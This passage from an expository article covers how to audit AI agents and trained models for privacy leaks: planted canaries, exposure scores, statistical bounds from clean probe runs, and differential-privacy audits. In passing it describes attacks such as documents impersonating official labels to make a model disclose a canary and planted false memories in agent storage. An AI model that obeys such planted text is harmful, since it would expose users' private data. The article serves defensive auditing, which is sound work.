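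Some strings are more likely than others even without a leak. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this in audits of fine-tuned models by subtracting each canary's log-probability before fine-tuning from its log-probability afterward. For an agent, a reasonable equivalent would be to score the same strings with and without the retrieved notes in the context.

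### Making the agent choose

An auditor who can see only the agent's text can ask a multiple-choice question from B's account. The auditor lists the canary among 15 decoys in the same format, in random order, and asks which one appears in the agent's notes. A random guess is right one time in 16, so a single question can show at most 4 bits of exposure. Over 100 canaries, guessing would give about six correct answers, and 20 would be very hard to explain without a leak.

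Asking the agent to choose between the canary and one random decoy at a time comes closer to exposure. The share of decoys that the agent prefers to the canary replaces the share that the model finds more likely. An agent that knows nothing about the canary will choose it half the time, which gives the usual baseline of 1 bit. But demonstrating a high score takes a great many pairings. If the agent chooses the canary in all of 1,000 independent pairings, the auditor can claim only about 8.4 bits with 95% confidence, and claiming 30 bits would take about three billion such pairings.

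*ContextLeak* uses a related test without decoys. A coin toss decides whether the canary goes into the private examples in the prompt. The auditor then asks the model to give one answer if the canary is present and another if it is not, and infers from the output whether it was included. An accuracy of 50% is chance, and 100% is complete leakage. Random hexadecimal strings with a direct question worked well on most of the models, although one Llama model needed a different kind of query. This test measures whether the presence of a secret changes the output, which is a form of membership inference.

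Naming the canary in the question can distort the test if the agent has memory. The string may help the agent's search find the note that contains it, so the result is closer to a worst case than to ordinary use. The agent may also save the question, which puts a copy of the canary in B's own account, so later matches are no longer evidence of a leak from another account. The auditor should therefore use a new canary for each question or reset the account's memory between questions.

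### Rank in the search index

An agent that searches by meaning ranks the stored notes by how close they are in meaning to B's request, closest first. An operator can look up where A's canary note falls in this ranking. If it ranks third among 100,000 notes, the exposure formula would give about 15 bits.

That figure resembles exposure, but it measures how easily the note would reach B if nothing blocked it. The search rank compares the note with everyone's other notes, so it can be high just because B asked about the same subject. Exposure compares the planted canary with other canaries the auditor could have planted, so a high score is evidence that the system holds this particular string.

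The canary's rank is therefore useful for checking the probes. Suppose the agent retrieves six notes. If the canary ranks third before the permission filter and is missing afterwards, the filter has blocked a note that B would otherwise have received. If it ranks 40,000th, its absence from B's context is almost no evidence about whether the filter works. The rank also can't reveal leaks that bypass the search, such as those from a faulty cache.

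### Counting recovered canaries

The simplest substitute is the extraction rate, the fraction of planted canaries that the probes recover. It needs only text and a detector, and it measures the outcome that people care about. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts only exact copies.

The extraction rate under exact matching counts only full recoveries, so an agent that reveals eight of nine digits gets the same score as one that reveals none. The rate also depends on the probes and the agent's settings, so a figure of 10% is meaningful only with a description of how the auditor asked.

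Mitchell and colleagues use a control group to account for lucky guesses, which Jarin and colleagues' study lacked. They give a model the first 50 tokens of each planted canary and count how often it supplies the next ten, allowing for a few errors. They then repeat the test with canaries they never planted and subtract the second count from the first. If a model completes 12 of 100 planted canaries and 9 of 100 unplanted ones, only three of the 12 are evidence of memorisation.

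### Could a match be an accident?

Random strings make lucky guesses rare, but an audit that watches a large service compares many strings with many canaries. If both are random and in the same format,

expected accidental matches = live canaries × strings in the outputs ÷ possible strings

A live canary is one that the auditor has planted and is still looking for. Chen and colleagues used a format with about 5.6 billion possible strings (about 32.4 bits), such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829. With 1,000 live canaries and a million random strings of that format in the outputs, the expected number of accidental matches is 1,000 × 1,000,000 ÷ 5.6 billion, or about 0.18. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 16%, which is too high if the audit is meant to treat every match as a leak. A billion such strings would produce about 180 false alarms.

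Few documents contain strings in such an odd format, so the real number should be lower. A format that resembles the service's own order numbers or licence keys would be a poor choice, because more documents would contain strings like it. The formula also assumes that every string is equally likely. Language models produce some words and numbers more often than others, so a canary should come from a random number generator, not a language model.

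Longer canaries are an easy solution. A 128-bit canary is 32 hexadecimal characters long, and with the same 1,000 canaries and million strings, the expected number of accidental matches is about 3 × 10^-30. But only the characters that the detector checks count. If it accepts the first eight characters as a match, in case the agent cuts the string short, it checks only 32 bits and the expected number rises to 0.23. Tolerating errors also makes accidental matches more likely, because a detector that allows one wrong digit in a nine-digit number accepts 82 strings instead of one.

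### High and low exposure across a boundary

Suppose a provider trains a model on A's conversations and finds that A's canary has a high exposure. All users share the model's parameters, so information about A's text is now within reach of every other user, even if no one has extracted it. How serious this is depends on the format and on what users can do. The Smart Compose canary had an exposure of 10 bits, which made it about 1,000 times as likely as a random phrase, but no one could have extracted it with the methods of the time.

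Low exposure is much weaker evidence. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B to sort bank customers' questions and planted a four-digit code in some of the examples. When the code was visible in the input during training, the model learned to copy it. After 64 repetitions, the median exposure measured with the code hidden was below 1.2, which is practically chance. But when the code was visible, the model copied it every time, even after the researchers swapped in a different code. When the code was hidden from the input during training, the model had to produce it from the rest of the example, and the median exposure reached the maximum of 13.29 within 16 repetitions.

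When an agent retrieves another user's note, the canary is in the model's context, and the model can copy it whatever its exposure was. A model can therefore have an exposure score near 1 even if the agent reveals another tenant's data whenever the search filter fails.

Even when a low score is used only as evidence about the parameters, it depends on how the auditor planted the canary. Schwarzschild and colleagues raised the median exposure in a smaller model from 3.26 to 6.80 by moving each canary's eight appearances from the first fifth of training to the last. In a model that also reads images, adding other canaries to the training data raised the median for canaries planted once from 4.11 to 6.99. They warn against treating low exposure as a general guarantee of privacy. Panda and colleagues likewise argue that developers who plant hard-to-memorise canaries will underestimate what their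 models leak.

A provider that stores conversations and trains on them needs two audits, because a canary can be in the model's parameters even if it appears in no other user's context.

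## What does a run of probes without a leak prove?

A run of probes without a leak puts an upper bound on the leak rate for queries like those probes. More probes lower the bound, while missed leaks and near-duplicate probes raise it. Adding probes can't reveal a fault on a code path that none of them takes, so finding such a fault depends on which paths the auditor tries.

### From zero leaks to a ceiling

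Suppose each probe independently has probability p of producing a leak, and the detector never misses one. The chance of seeing no leak in n probes is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the leak rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, it is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is about −p. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when no patient in a trial had a particular side effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that also works at other confidence levels. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05 and the approximation becomes 4.6/n.

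| Probes without a leak | Exact 95% bound | 3/n | Leaks a day at that rate, with a million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | 3.72% | 3.80% | 37,200 |
| 300 | 0.994% | 1.00% | 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.100% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 1 |

If a service with a million daily queries leaks on one query in 100,000, it leaks ten times a day, and an audit of 3,000 probes would miss this 97% of the time. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 clean trials, while 0.1% takes 2,995 and 0.001% takes 299,572. Even if each of the 62,000 probing turns in Jarin and colleagues' audit had been an independent test for strangers' data, and all had come back clean, the 95% upper bound would still have allowed 48 leaks a day on a service of this size.

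Kaur also argues against dismissing clean results, because they can be strong evidence against common failures. If a service leaked on 1% of queries, 300 probes would all come back clean only 4.9% of the time, whereas a service with no leaks would always pass. A clean run therefore multiplies the odds of no leaks, relative to a 1% leak rate, by about 20. If the alternative is a leak on one query in 100,000, a clean run is 99.7% likely even with the leak, so the odds barely change.

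### Leaks that the audit fails to register

If the audit detects only a share s of leaks (its sensitivity), each probe raises an alarm with probability s × p, where p is the leak rate. A clean run gives an upper bound on s × p, so the auditor must divide that bound by s to get the bound on p. With 300 clean probes and a sensitivity of 40%, the bound on the leak rate is 0.994% ÷ 0.4, or about 2.5%. Lowering it to 1% would take about 750 clean probes. A detector that misses only 7.4% of leaks, like the judge in the benchmark of agent teams, would give a bound of 1.07% with 300 clean probes, but sensitivity can be far lower when an agent rewords the canary.

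The auditor also has to estimate the sensitivity, usually from a positive control. Suppose the auditor creates 20 leaks on purpose and the detector finds eight. The true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 19%. To keep 95% confidence overall, the auditor can allow a 2.5% chance of error in each of the two estimates, which gives a ceiling of about 6.4%. With 200 deliberate leaks and 80 detections, the ceiling would be about 3.7%. Both ceilings are valid only if the deliberate leaks resemble real ones. A detector that finds every string copied directly into B's context may do much worse when the leak is a summary.

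Medical reviewers face the same problem when a trial finds no harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the trial's investigators looked for harm, how many patients they included and how long they followed them, and it gives the rule of three for the upper limit on the rate of harm. Duration matters for agents too, since a note saved today may not surface until a related request weeks later.

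Another way to correct for an imperfect detector is to have people check a random sample of sessions, including some that the detector passed. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, tried this on records of coding agents to show that the chance of meeting a new kind of failure was below 10%. Without the method, they would have had to go through 3,045 sessions and reliably label all of them. With it, they needed reliable labels for only 896 sessions but had to go through 8,943.

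### Probes that repeat each other

The n in the formula counts independent probes. Suppose the auditor runs 300 probes on ten accounts, 30 on each. If an account's settings or stored notes affect all of its probes, their results will tend to agree. The intra-account correlation ρ measures this on a scale from 0, where results on one account are no more alike than results on different accounts, to 1, where they always agree. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of probes by the design effect, which for m probes per account is

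1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8

With a correlation of 0.2, the 300 probes count as roughly 44 independent probes, and the bound rises from 1% to about 6.6%. These figures are only a design-effect approximation. Kaur warns against treating the reduced number as a real sample size and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each account has its own leak rate drawn from a beta distribution.

With the same correlation, the beta-binomial model gives a ceiling of about 3.3%. But a correlation of 0.2 could also arise if a quarter of the accounts leaked on a quarter of their probes and the rest never leaked, and then the ceiling would be about 6.5%. The auditor can't determine which pattern is right, or even what the correlation is, from a clean run, because all the results are the same. The auditor needs evidence from past incidents or from a deliberately broken copy of the system. Without it,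 6.5% is the safer figure to report.

If all probes on an account always gave the same result, the audit would amount to ten trials, with a ceiling of 25.9%. Running a thousand more probes on the same ten accounts would not lower that figure, but testing new accounts would.

What counts as one trial can greatly change the result. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh (2026)*, a protocol for evaluating AI systems, reports no false admissions among 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false admission rate. Counting each combination of component and test regime separately gives 54 cases and a limit of 5.4%. The protocol bases its verdict on the higher figure, which it compares with a tolerance of 20% set before the test.

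Skilled testers who adapt each question to the last answer have the same difficulty. Kaur counts 100 such probes by one expert as a single trial, and says an independent repeat needs a fresh start with a different operator or random seed. One trial can still be strong evidence. If a campaign raises an alarm on 90% of faulty systems and 10% of sound ones, a single clean campaign multiplies the odds that the system is sound by nine. This claim requires a positive control, because the 90% has to be measured on systems known to be faulty.

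### The auditor's queries and everyone else's

The bound applies to queries drawn the same way as the auditor's probes. Kaur shows that a clean result on one distribution of queries places no limit on leakage under another unless something links the two. The requests that cause leaks might make up a tiny share of the test but most of the real traffic. An auditor's test account might hold ten invoices, while a real customer has years of notes, forwarded e-mails and half-finished tasks.

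The auditor can correct for a difference in the mix of requests if they know its size. Suppose no kind of request is more than ten times as common among users as among the probes, and requests of the same kind are equally likely to leak in both. The users' leak rate is then at most ten times the probes' rate, so 300 clean probes give a ceiling of 9.9% on the users' rate. Li and colleagues extend their method similarly by giving more weight to tasks more common in real use than in the test. The auditor can't make this correction if users make some kind of request that the audit never includes.

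Even the wording of a request can matter. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model rewrite each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways that weren't meant to trick the target model. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B rose from about one in 8 million with the original wording to 28% with the worst rewrite. These figures measure harmful answers and don't carry over to leaks of stored data, but they are a reason for caution about an audit that asks for the canary in only one way.

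An attacker will look for the wording that works best, so the average leak rate over ordinary queries is weak evidence of how often an attack would succeed. In Zhu (2026), *Document-Authored Control-Signal Impersonation*, the rate at which one model disclosed a canary rose from 0% to 10.5% when a retrieved document contained text made to look like an official label.

### Random leaks and broken code paths

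A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may withhold a fact 999 times and reveal it on the next try. Repeating a probe can find leaks that a single attempt would miss. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to several small open-weight models. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

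Other leaks are deterministic. If a database query lacks its tenant filter, it can return another company's documents every time the conditions are the same. A single probe will find the fault, but only if it takes that path. For example, Margalit and colleagues found a gap in direct fetches that no number of ordinary searches would have exposed.

The bound still holds for deterministic faults if the probes are drawn at random from real use, because chance then determines whether a probe takes the faulty path. If one query in 100,000 takes it, the auditor needs about 300,000 random probes for a 95% chance of finding the fault, but only one probe designed to take that path. Running the same probe 300 times on software that behaves identically each time counts as one test, so the rule of three doesn't apply.

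Many real faults occur only on a particular path through the system, and even then only by chance. The ChatGPT fault of March 2023 depended on a shared pool of connections and on a request being dropped at the wrong moment. To detect it, an auditor would have had to create those conditions and repeat the test many times.

Li and colleagues note that software testers usually try to cover the possible inputs evenly, while tests of AI systems aim to cover the ways people will use them. An agent needs both kinds of test because it combines a model with ordinary software. Their own method is of the second kind and is most useful once an audit has found something. After engineers fix the known leaks, the next session could still reveal a new kind. The classic Good–Turing estimate of that chance is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of sessions. Three such kinds in 300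 sessions would suggest a chance of about 1%.

Li and colleagues turn this idea into an upper bound that stays valid however often the tester checks it. In their data, which had 538 categories of failure, the bound took an average of 3,045 sessions to fall below 10%. If a run has no failures, any failure would be a new kind, so the quantity they bound is the failure rate.

### A rule that keeps the fact out

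When a boundary is deterministic, reasoning about the rule the software applies can establish more than counting clean probes. *Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026) takes this approach for a personal agent that serves its owner in private and group chats.

Each stored item F carries an audience, Aud(F), consisting of the people present when the agent recorded it. V(C) is the set of people who can see the current conversation C. The software may add the item to the assembled context only if

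V(C) ⊆ Aud(F)

The agent can use a fact only if everyone now present was in the fact's original audience. If Alice tells the agent something in a private chat, the audience is Alice and the owner, so the agent cannot use it in a group that includes Bob. But if Alice and Bob both heard something in the group, the agent can recall it later in a private chat with either of them.

The software admits an item only if every current viewer belongs to the item's audience, so no admitted item reaches an outsider. Any subset of a group can see at least as much as the full group, because an item that everyone in the group may see is also allowed for the subset. When the software can't tell who is present, it treats everyone as a viewer and admits only public items.

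The rule also limits what an attacker can do by planting false memories. A planted item gets the audience of the conversation where the attacker planted it, regardless of its text. It may still mislead people in that audience, including the owner, but it cannot spread to anyone else.

Liu tested an implementation on 79 synthetic scenarios from 13 families, including attempts to pry, planted content and unclear lists of participants. No forbidden fact entered the assembled context in any scenario. The agent still received everything it was allowed to have in all 79, so the implementation did not avoid leaks by withholding too much. It also fell back to public information in all 16 scenarios where it should have.

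If these scenarios were random, independent trials, zero leaks in 79 would bound the leak rate at 3.7%. If the scenarios in each family always had the same result, there would be only 13 trials, and the bound would be 20.6%. Neither bound applies, because Liu chose the families to cover particular situations, and the rule always gives the same answer for the same lists of people. Liu therefore bases the claim on the design, writing that the result "holds by construction rather than by measured attack success". No number of clean probes could establish a leak rate of zero, but the rate across this boundary is zero if the software applies the rule everywhere and the lists are right.

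### What tests add to a proof

A proof about a rule doesn't show that the software applies it everywhere. Liu checked every route by which stored memory can enter a prompt, including recent messages, long-term summaries and a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between people and things. The rule could not be applied to one kind of item, the graph's summary of a person, because it might combine facts from several audiences without recording where each came from. Liu's system therefore withholds these summaries from everyone except the owner. The 79 scenarios would have been unlikely to reveal this problem, since the test run planted no facts in the graph.

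The proof also assumes that the messaging platform correctly reports who is in a conversation. If two people share a login, or the platform leaves a guest off the list, the software will apply the rule to the wrong list of people. An auditor can test the platform and the agent together by planting a canary in a private chat and looking for it from the guest's account. Liu's claim also covers only what enters the context, not the safety of the agent's actions, so caches and tools need separate tests.

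A positive control should show that each test can fail. Liu compares the results with a version without the audience rule, in which all 79 scenarios contain a forbidden fact. Liu describes this version as a projection that includes those facts by construction. The comparison shows that every scenario had something to find, but it is a weaker control than switching off the check in a test copy and watching a canary come through each route. Arceo and Narsing came close to this by running the same probes with and without their permission gate.

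Tests also help catch mistakes introduced by later changes. If a developer adds a new search function next month, the proof will still be correct, but the function may not apply the rule. One canary on the new route would probably reveal the mistake, even though the formula for random leaks gives a ceiling of 95% on the leak rate after one clean probe, which is too high to be useful.

### Dividing the probes among routes

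An auditor who samples ordinary queries at random may never try a rarely used route. Stratified probing avoids this by dividing the possible probes into groups, such as routes or types of memory, and fixing how many to run in each. The auditor can then calculate a separate bound for each group. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes using the rule of three this way in drug safety, with patients grouped by age or gender.

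The upper bound on the leak rate is higher for groups with fewer probes. If the auditor spreads 300 clean probes evenly over six routes, each route gets 50 and a bound of 5.8%. For 95% confidence that all six bounds hold at once, each has to be about 9.1%. An even split can also raise the bound on the overall leak rate. If one route carries 80% of the traffic but gets only 50 of the 300 probes, the overall bound is about 4.7%. Dividing the probes in proportion to traffic keeps it at 1%, but leaves very few for the rare routes.

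Neyman allocation, the classical way to divide samples among groups when estimating an average, assigns them in proportion to each group's size multiplied by the spread of its results. This works badly for an audit without leaks because the results have no spread, so the formula, applied literally, would assign no more probes to a route that had passed its first few. *TS-Neyman (2026)* adapts the method for cases where the tester learns during the test, and addresses uncertainty about the spread by repeatedly drawing plausible values for it. A simpler safeguard for a leakage audit is to set a minimum number of probes for every route.

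Stratification may do little to improve the accuracy of an estimated average. In one experiment in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation (2026)*, equal and proportional allocation each cut squared error by about 9% compared with simple random sampling, and an approximate Neyman allocation cut it by about 16%. The main benefit of stratifying a leakage audit is that every known route gets tested.

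### Estimating leaks too rare to count

Some recent methods estimate the rate of failures that direct testing would almost never show. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and correct for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the real one to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Even ruling out a rate that high by direct testing would take about 30,000 samples without a failure.

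The method needs access to the model's weights and a reliable judge. Its estimate can also be far off if the altered model fails in different ways from the real one. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) applied the same kind of correction to insecure code. On one task its estimate was nearly 80 times too low, because the altered model hardly ever wrote the insecure programs that the real model wrote.

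Their own method compares two versions of a model, one from before some safety training and one from after. It reverses the training's effect on the token probabilities, then pushes them further in the same direction until failures are common. It uses about 1,000 labelled outputs to measure how often this exaggerated model fails and how fast the logarithm of that rate is changing, then extends a straight line back to the safety-trained model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of rates measured directly, some of which were only a few in 100,000. One of the misses was about eight times too low and another was five times too high. The estimate depends on the line staying straight over a range where the tester has no labelled data, and the evidence comes from one small model writing short pieces of code.

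Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small set of queries to predict the riskiest query in a much larger set. They calculate how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted output, even if it never does so in the test. Then they fit a line to the ten highest scores, using a result from the statistics of extreme events, and extend it to the larger set. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten. Across all their misuse settings, 34% of forecasts underestimated the risk of the worst query, which is the more dangerous error in a safety test. The method assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, so an attacker who adapts can defeat it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies extreme-value forecasts to agents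 and trains them so that a small set of tasks better predicts their worst failures.

Canaries suit the approach of Jones and colleagues because an operator with access to token probabilities can calculate the chance that the model will output one exact string. This could help when an agent is allowed to see a secret but must not pass it on, for example when a user's health notes are in the context while the agent writes to a stranger. None of these methods can estimate how often a cache or a search filter fails, because making the model more likely to reveal what is in its context doesn't put A's canary into B's context.

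## How do canaries give a lower bound on privacy loss?

An auditor can plant a canary in some runs of a system, leave it out of others, and guess from the outputs which runs had it. If the guesses are right more often than chance would explain, the outputs must depend on the canary. Differential privacy measures this dependence by the privacy loss, ε, and the audit gives a lower bound on ε. A high bound shows, at a stated confidence, that the system leaks, but the bound may be low only because the auditor guessed badly.

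### What differential privacy limits

Differential privacy compares what a randomised program does with and without one person's record. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them has an extra record. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, define a program M as (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair in either order and every set of outputs S,

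P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

If ε and δ are both zero, the record makes no difference to the output. As ε grows, the two probabilities can differ more, making it easier to tell whether the record was included. Suppose a fair coin flip decides whether to include the record, and someone who sees the output guesses whether it was included. If δ is zero, no guessing method can be right more than e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time.

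| ε | Largest ratio of probabilities (e^ε) | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88.1% |
| 4 | 55 | 98.2% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

The limit holds for the most revealing output and for an observer who already knows every other record.

The δ allows for rare failures. It is usually tiny, such as 10^-5, but it matters a great deal for canaries. Suppose a system reveals a planted random string in one run out of a million and never produces that string when it is not planted. The ratio of the two probabilities is infinite, so no finite ε satisfies the definition if δ is zero, but a δ of 10^-5 allows this leak even when ε is zero, because the leak's probability is below δ.

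A privacy proof for a program gives an upper bound on ε. If an audit produces a lower bound above that, then unless the audit drew an unlikely sample, either the proof is wrong or the software doesn't do what the proof assumes.

### From guesses to a bound

The auditor needs a rule for saying "present" or "absent" after seeing an output. Let S be all the outputs for which the rule says "present". The true-positive rate (TPR) is the probability of getting such an output when the canary was planted, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the same probability when it was not. Putting these into the definition gives

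TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, so ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR)

The definition also applies with the datasets swapped and to the outputs for which the rule says "absent". This gives the mirror image:

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ, so ε ≥ ln((1 − FPR − δ)/(1 − TPR))

Both lower bounds hold, so the auditor can use the higher one. If the rule detects 60% of planted canaries and raises false alarms in 5% of runs without one, the first formula gives ln(12), or about 2.5, and the second gives only 0.9. If the rule detects 99% but raises false alarms in 40% of runs without one, the first gives 0.9 and the second gives 4.1. The second bound is higher in this case because the rule rarely misses a planted canary, which makes an "absent" result reliable, and that reliability is also evidence of leakage.

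These are the true rates, which the auditor doesn't know. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) shows what can go wrong if the auditor uses measured rates instead. Suppose the rule outputs "present" only once in the audit and happens to be correct. The measured false-positive rate is zero, so the formula gives an infinite ε. Two more trials could add one false positive and one false negative, and the bound would drop to zero.

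Auditors therefore usually apply the Clopper–Pearson method, which replaces each measured rate with a cautious one. For the true-positive rate, they use the lower value at which a result at least as good as theirs would occur only 2.5% of the time. For the false-positive rate, they use the higher value at which so few false alarms would occur only 2.5% of the time. The two allowances for error add up to the usual 5%, and the mirror image uses the same two limits, so it needs no further allowance. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) also discusses an interval for the ratio of the two rates and a Bayesian method. The Bayesian method often gives much tighter results, but it describes uncertainty differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

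### The ceiling set by the number of trials

Suppose an auditor runs 100 trials with the canary and 100 without, detects every canary and has no false alarms. The leak is total. But the cautious true-positive rate is 0.025^(1/100), or 96.4%, the cautious false-positive rate is 3.6%, and with δ at zero

ε ≥ ln(0.964/0.036) = 3.28

No result from 200 trials could give a higher figure at this confidence.

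| Trials with and without the canary | Highest ε that a perfect result can certify |
|---|---|
| 10 each | 0.81 |
| 100 each | 3.28 |
| 1,000 each | 5.60 |
| 10,000 each | 7.91 |
| 1,000,000 each | 12.51 |

Running ten times as many trials raises the largest ε an audit can certify by only 2.3. Certifying an ε of 8 takes about 11,000 trials of each kind with no mistakes, and an ε of 20 would take about 1.8 billion. To interpret a result such as "ε ≥ 3.28", a reader therefore needs to know how many trials the auditor ran, because a complete leak tested with few trials could give the same bound as a moderate leak tested with many.

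When the leak is this severe, bounding δ can be more informative than bounding ε. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) describes fixing ε at the claimed value and computing a lower bound on δ. If a provider claims an ε of 1, the perfect result from 100 trials of each kind shows that δ is at least 0.964 − 2.718 × 0.036, or about 0.87, which is too large for the guarantee to offer meaningful protection.

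Small counts can also reduce a seemingly useful bound to zero. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the rule returns "present" 11 times among the runs with the canary and once among the same number of runs without it. The raw ratio gives an ε of 2.4. After the Clopper–Pearson correction, the bound is zero whether each group had 1,000 runs or 100,000, because the counts are so small.

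More trials don't help if the attack is weak. *Canaries in the Bank* (Aketi, Ullah and Gade, 2026) audits a method for generating synthetic text from users' private data. A server proposes candidate texts, each user votes for those closest to their own, and the server sees only the vote totals with noise added. The audit used a million trials with an invented or real "canary user" and a million without. The theoretical ε was 1.695. The best lower bound was 0.68 when the canary user's records were ordinary reviews or tweets, and 1.11 when they were random strings. Sampling error explains very little of the gap between 1.11 and 1.695, since two million trials could have certified an ε far above 1.695.

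### Many canaries in one training run

Each trial in an audit of a trained model traditionally requires training the model again. Certifying an ε of 8 would take 22,000 training runs even if the auditor never guessed wrong, which is impractical for a large language model. Steinke and colleagues found a way to get thousands of trials from a single training run.

The auditor prepares a set of canaries, say 5,000, and flips a fair coin for each one to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training the model once, the auditor scores every canary, for example by how much training improved the model's prediction of it. The auditor guesses "included" for the highest scores and "excluded" for the lowest, with the option to abstain on those in the middle, and then counts the correct guesses.

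Before training, the odds that a given canary is included are 1 to 1. If the training method satisfies differential privacy with δ at zero, any particular trained model is at most e^ε times as likely with the canary as without it. By Bayes' rule, seeing the model can therefore shift the odds to at most e^ε to 1, a probability of e^ε/(1 + e^ε). This limit holds for each guess even if the guesser knows how all the other coins fell. The chance of getting at least a given number of r guesses right is therefore no higher than under a binomial distribution, where each of r independent guesses is right with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

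The lower bound is the largest ε that the result rules out. If 90 of 100 guesses are correct, the success probability is at least 83.6% with 95% confidence, so ε is at least ln(0.836/0.164), or 1.63. Using the observed 90% without allowing for luck would give ln(9), or 2.20. The number of guesses also limits how large a bound the auditor can certify. With every guess correct, the bound is 3.49 for 100 guesses and 7.42 for 5,000.

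Steinke and colleagues tested this on an image classifier trained with DP-SGD, the standard method of private training, which limits each example's influence and adds noise at every step. They planted 5,000 canaries in a training set of 50,000 and saw every intermediate step. For theoretical privacy losses of 1, 2, 4 and 8, one run gave lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. The canaries lowered the model's accuracy by about two percentage points at the highest setting. The researchers tried several numbers of guesses and reported the best result, which they acknowledge makes the real confidence lower than the stated 95%. The bounds were much looser when the auditor could plant only ordinary images and see only the final model.

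Auditing over many training runs can give a tighter lower bound than auditing over one. In an idealised example of a one-run audit, Steinke and colleagues release each of 100,000 coin flips with Gaussian noise (random errors that follow a bell curve), at a level where the true ε is 4.38 for a δ of 10^-5. The best lower bound on ε their method can give is 2.675, from 1,439 correct guesses out of 1,510.

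Part of the gap between the certified and true privacy loss comes from δ. The proof has to allow for a program whose permitted failures all happen in the same run. In this example, that means assuming such failures could account for about 1.3% of the guesses being right, which is a large allowance when only 4.7% of guesses were wrong. Realistic programs don't behave like that, but Steinke and colleagues found no general way to exclude the ones that do. When they replaced the Gaussian noise with a scheme that occasionally misreports a coin flip, and set δ to zero, 10,000 guesses were enough to certify a privacy loss of at least 3.87, when the true value was 4.

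A one-run audit still requires someone to choose at random, before training starts, which canaries to include. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) proposes a method for models that are already trained. The method compares records known to have been in the training data with records known to have been left out, and corrects for other differences between the two groups. Without that correction, an auditor could mistake a difference in subject or date for evidence of memorisation.

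### Leaks that a single run cannot show

In *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025) asked how close one-run audits can get to the true ε with the best possible canaries and guesses. They give three simple programs that provide no privacy by the strict definition (δ = 0), yet a one-run audit detects almost no privacy loss in them.

The first program picks one record at random and publishes it. The auditor learns everything about one canary and nothing about the thousands of others, so a large set of guesses will be right about half the time. The second program usually publishes nothing but occasionally publishes the entire dataset. If it does so in 1% of runs, a single run will almost certainly reveal nothing, and the auditor's expected accuracy is 50.5%. The ChatGPT fault of March 2023 also leaked data only rarely. An audit with few runs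 is likely to miss rare leaks like these, however many canaries it plants.

The third program takes a list of zeros and ones and publishes only whether the number of ones is odd or even. Someone who knows all the entries but one can work out the last entry. But in a one-run audit, coin flips decide all the entries, so the published answer doesn't help in guessing any of them. Keinan and colleagues call this interference, and it is the main obstacle when they audit DP-SGD, which adds the effects of many examples together.

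In principle, repeated training with the right pair of datasets has none of these gaps, and its bound approaches the true ε as the number of runs grows. The bound from a one-run audit approaches the true ε only if adding canaries keeps increasing the number whose privacy loss is close to the worst case. This happens when a program handles each record separately.

Auditors can reduce interference between canaries. Keinan and colleagues let the auditor see the true answer for each canary after guessing it, and use that answer in later guesses. In a simplified version of DP-SGD, this gave higher bounds than the ordinary method, and the bounds kept rising as canaries were added, while the ordinary method's began to fall. *Detectability without Interference* (Dagréou, Dorseuil et al., 2026) instead designs canaries to disturb each other as little as possible. Some auditors still prefer to train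 the model repeatedly. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) avoids one-run methods because their results for DP-SGD aren't tight enough, even when the auditor has extensive access.

### How much the auditor must know about everyone else's data

In *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing*, Haghifam, Smith and Ullman (2025) examine a different shortage, that of ordinary data an attacker can study beforehand to learn what the population looks like. Their "samples" are examples of this data, not trials or canaries.

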